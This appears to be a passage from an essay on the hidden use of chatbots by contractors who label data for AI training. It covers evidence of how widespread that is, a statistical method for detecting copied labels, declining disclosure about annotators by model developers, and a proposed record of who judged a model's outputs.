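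Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects. Two said contractors had been removed for using AI. One admitted using AI and shared what they described as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

Contractors who use AI are difficult to catch. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI detection tools, because they are unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and unusually fast work. They have to keep their reasons secret so that contractors don't learn what to hide.

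A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Cox doesn't say that this person rated ChatGPT or lost work over it. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, which is probably right for a single person. If annotators otherwise choose the better answer 80% of the time, one in 100 who always picks the worse answer lowers the share of correct labels to 79.2%.

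Hidden AI use could do more damage because contractors who consult the same chatbot will make the same mistakes. It also makes it harder to tell whose judgement a reward expresses than open AI feedback does. A developer that openly uses an AI evaluator knows which model made the judgement and what prompt it was given, but when a contractor secretly uses one, the developer knows neither and records the judgement as human.

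Such labels can also make an AI evaluator look better than it is. Suppose the evaluator agrees with people 75% of the time and with a chatbot 90% of the time. If the chatbot produced 30% of the "human" labels used to test the evaluator, the measured agreement would be 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 90%, or 79.5%.

### How common it is

Cox gives no measured rate of AI use, and the closest figures come from writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They used keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise AI text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

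For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed AI use in their data, though this doesn't show what share of the answers came from a model. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a crowdwork site, admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

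None of these rates applies directly to preference labels. Choosing between two short answers may take less time than consulting a chatbot, so contractors are less tempted to use one. The temptation is probably greater when they must read long answers, write critiques or draft rubrics.

Interviews suggest how AI use spreads among trainers. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in artificial intelligence", 2026) recounts what several AI trainers told *New Scientist* under pseudonyms. "Carol" first used a model to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income, and then found it easier to run everything through one. "Bob" broke the rules himself before he was promoted to a job catching others who did. He looked through random screenshots of workers' computers, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab.

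*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a statistical check for answers copied from a language model that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The developer has a model answer the same questions, then looks for agreement among annotators that the model's answers can't explain. People's own answers should show this extra agreement, while copied answers should not. The researchers found the expected difference in two datasets of subjective labels, using five language models. Their evidence is for cases where the developer's comparison answers come from the same model the annotators used, and a developer may not know which model that was.

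AI help doesn't always replace a person's judgement, and Skywork's annotators could use it openly. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, about half of the 120 researchers who gave an opinion accepted some AI help in crowdwork, such as correcting grammar, and 14 said it was never acceptable. A developer can only separate acceptable help from unacceptable help if annotators report what they used, which they are unlikely to do if they would lose their jobs for admitting to any.

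### Less disclosure about annotators

Annotators may not know whose judgement they are supposed to apply. 凤凰网 describes a contractor on a Mercor project, given the pseudonym Katya, whose managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

The public usually knows even less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) looked for answers to ten questions in the published documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The questions covered who chose the objectives, how developers hired and prepared annotators, how many labels they collected and which they discarded.

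Early projects described their annotators in some detail. OpenAI reported that 53% of InstructGPT's annotators lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and that 75% were under 35. Anthropic reported that the annotators for an early assistant all lived in the United States and that 68% were white. For GPT-4 and later models, Chalkidis found no further information about OpenAI's annotators. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says in general terms that outside platforms manage the workers who select preferred outputs, but does not say who those workers are. For half of the model families he examined, Chalkidis found no explicit statement of who had chosen the objectives.

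Developers that disclose less may still keep records. Chalkidis suggests that they may be protecting trade secrets, have little new to report or have replaced many human labels with AI ones. If the last explanation is right, disclosure is more useful, because outsiders who don't know the proportions of human and AI labels can't tell whether "human feedback" describes most of the reward or a small part of it. His survey dates from 2025, but Anthropic's September 2026 system card still omits those proportions.

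### What a record of judgements would contain

Chalkidis's questions provide a good basis for a record of who judged what. Combined with Coyne's distinctions and the calls for individual labels, they suggest that a developer should record:

- who wrote and approved the criteria, which version was in force, and which criterion takes priority in a conflict;
- whether evaluators were extending the developer's judgement, supplying evidence or exercising authority;
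- for each person, a code in place of a name, how the developer recruited and trained them, and any expertise or background relevant to the question;
- for each AI evaluator, the exact version, prompt and examples;
- every verdict before averaging, including ties and labels the developer later discarded, with the reason;
- any AI help an annotator had, which tool provided it and how far they relied on it;
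- how the verdicts became a reward, and what share came from people;
- who approved the reward and had the power to stop training.

Publishing the full record could expose annotators, since a profession, an age and a country may be enough to identify someone in a small group. A developer could instead publish totals and let an independent auditor inspect the rest. The record wouldn't show AI use that annotators hid, and a reward model combines so many labels that nobody could trace an answer to a particular person. But it could show, for example, that a model's treatment of slurs came from a policy that staff wrote and one AI evaluator applied, with no human review.

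As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act obliges most developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, what they designed the model to optimise for, where the data came from and how they selected it. Regulators can request this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. The Act does not specifically require them to record who judged the model's outputs, or how many of the judgements came from people.
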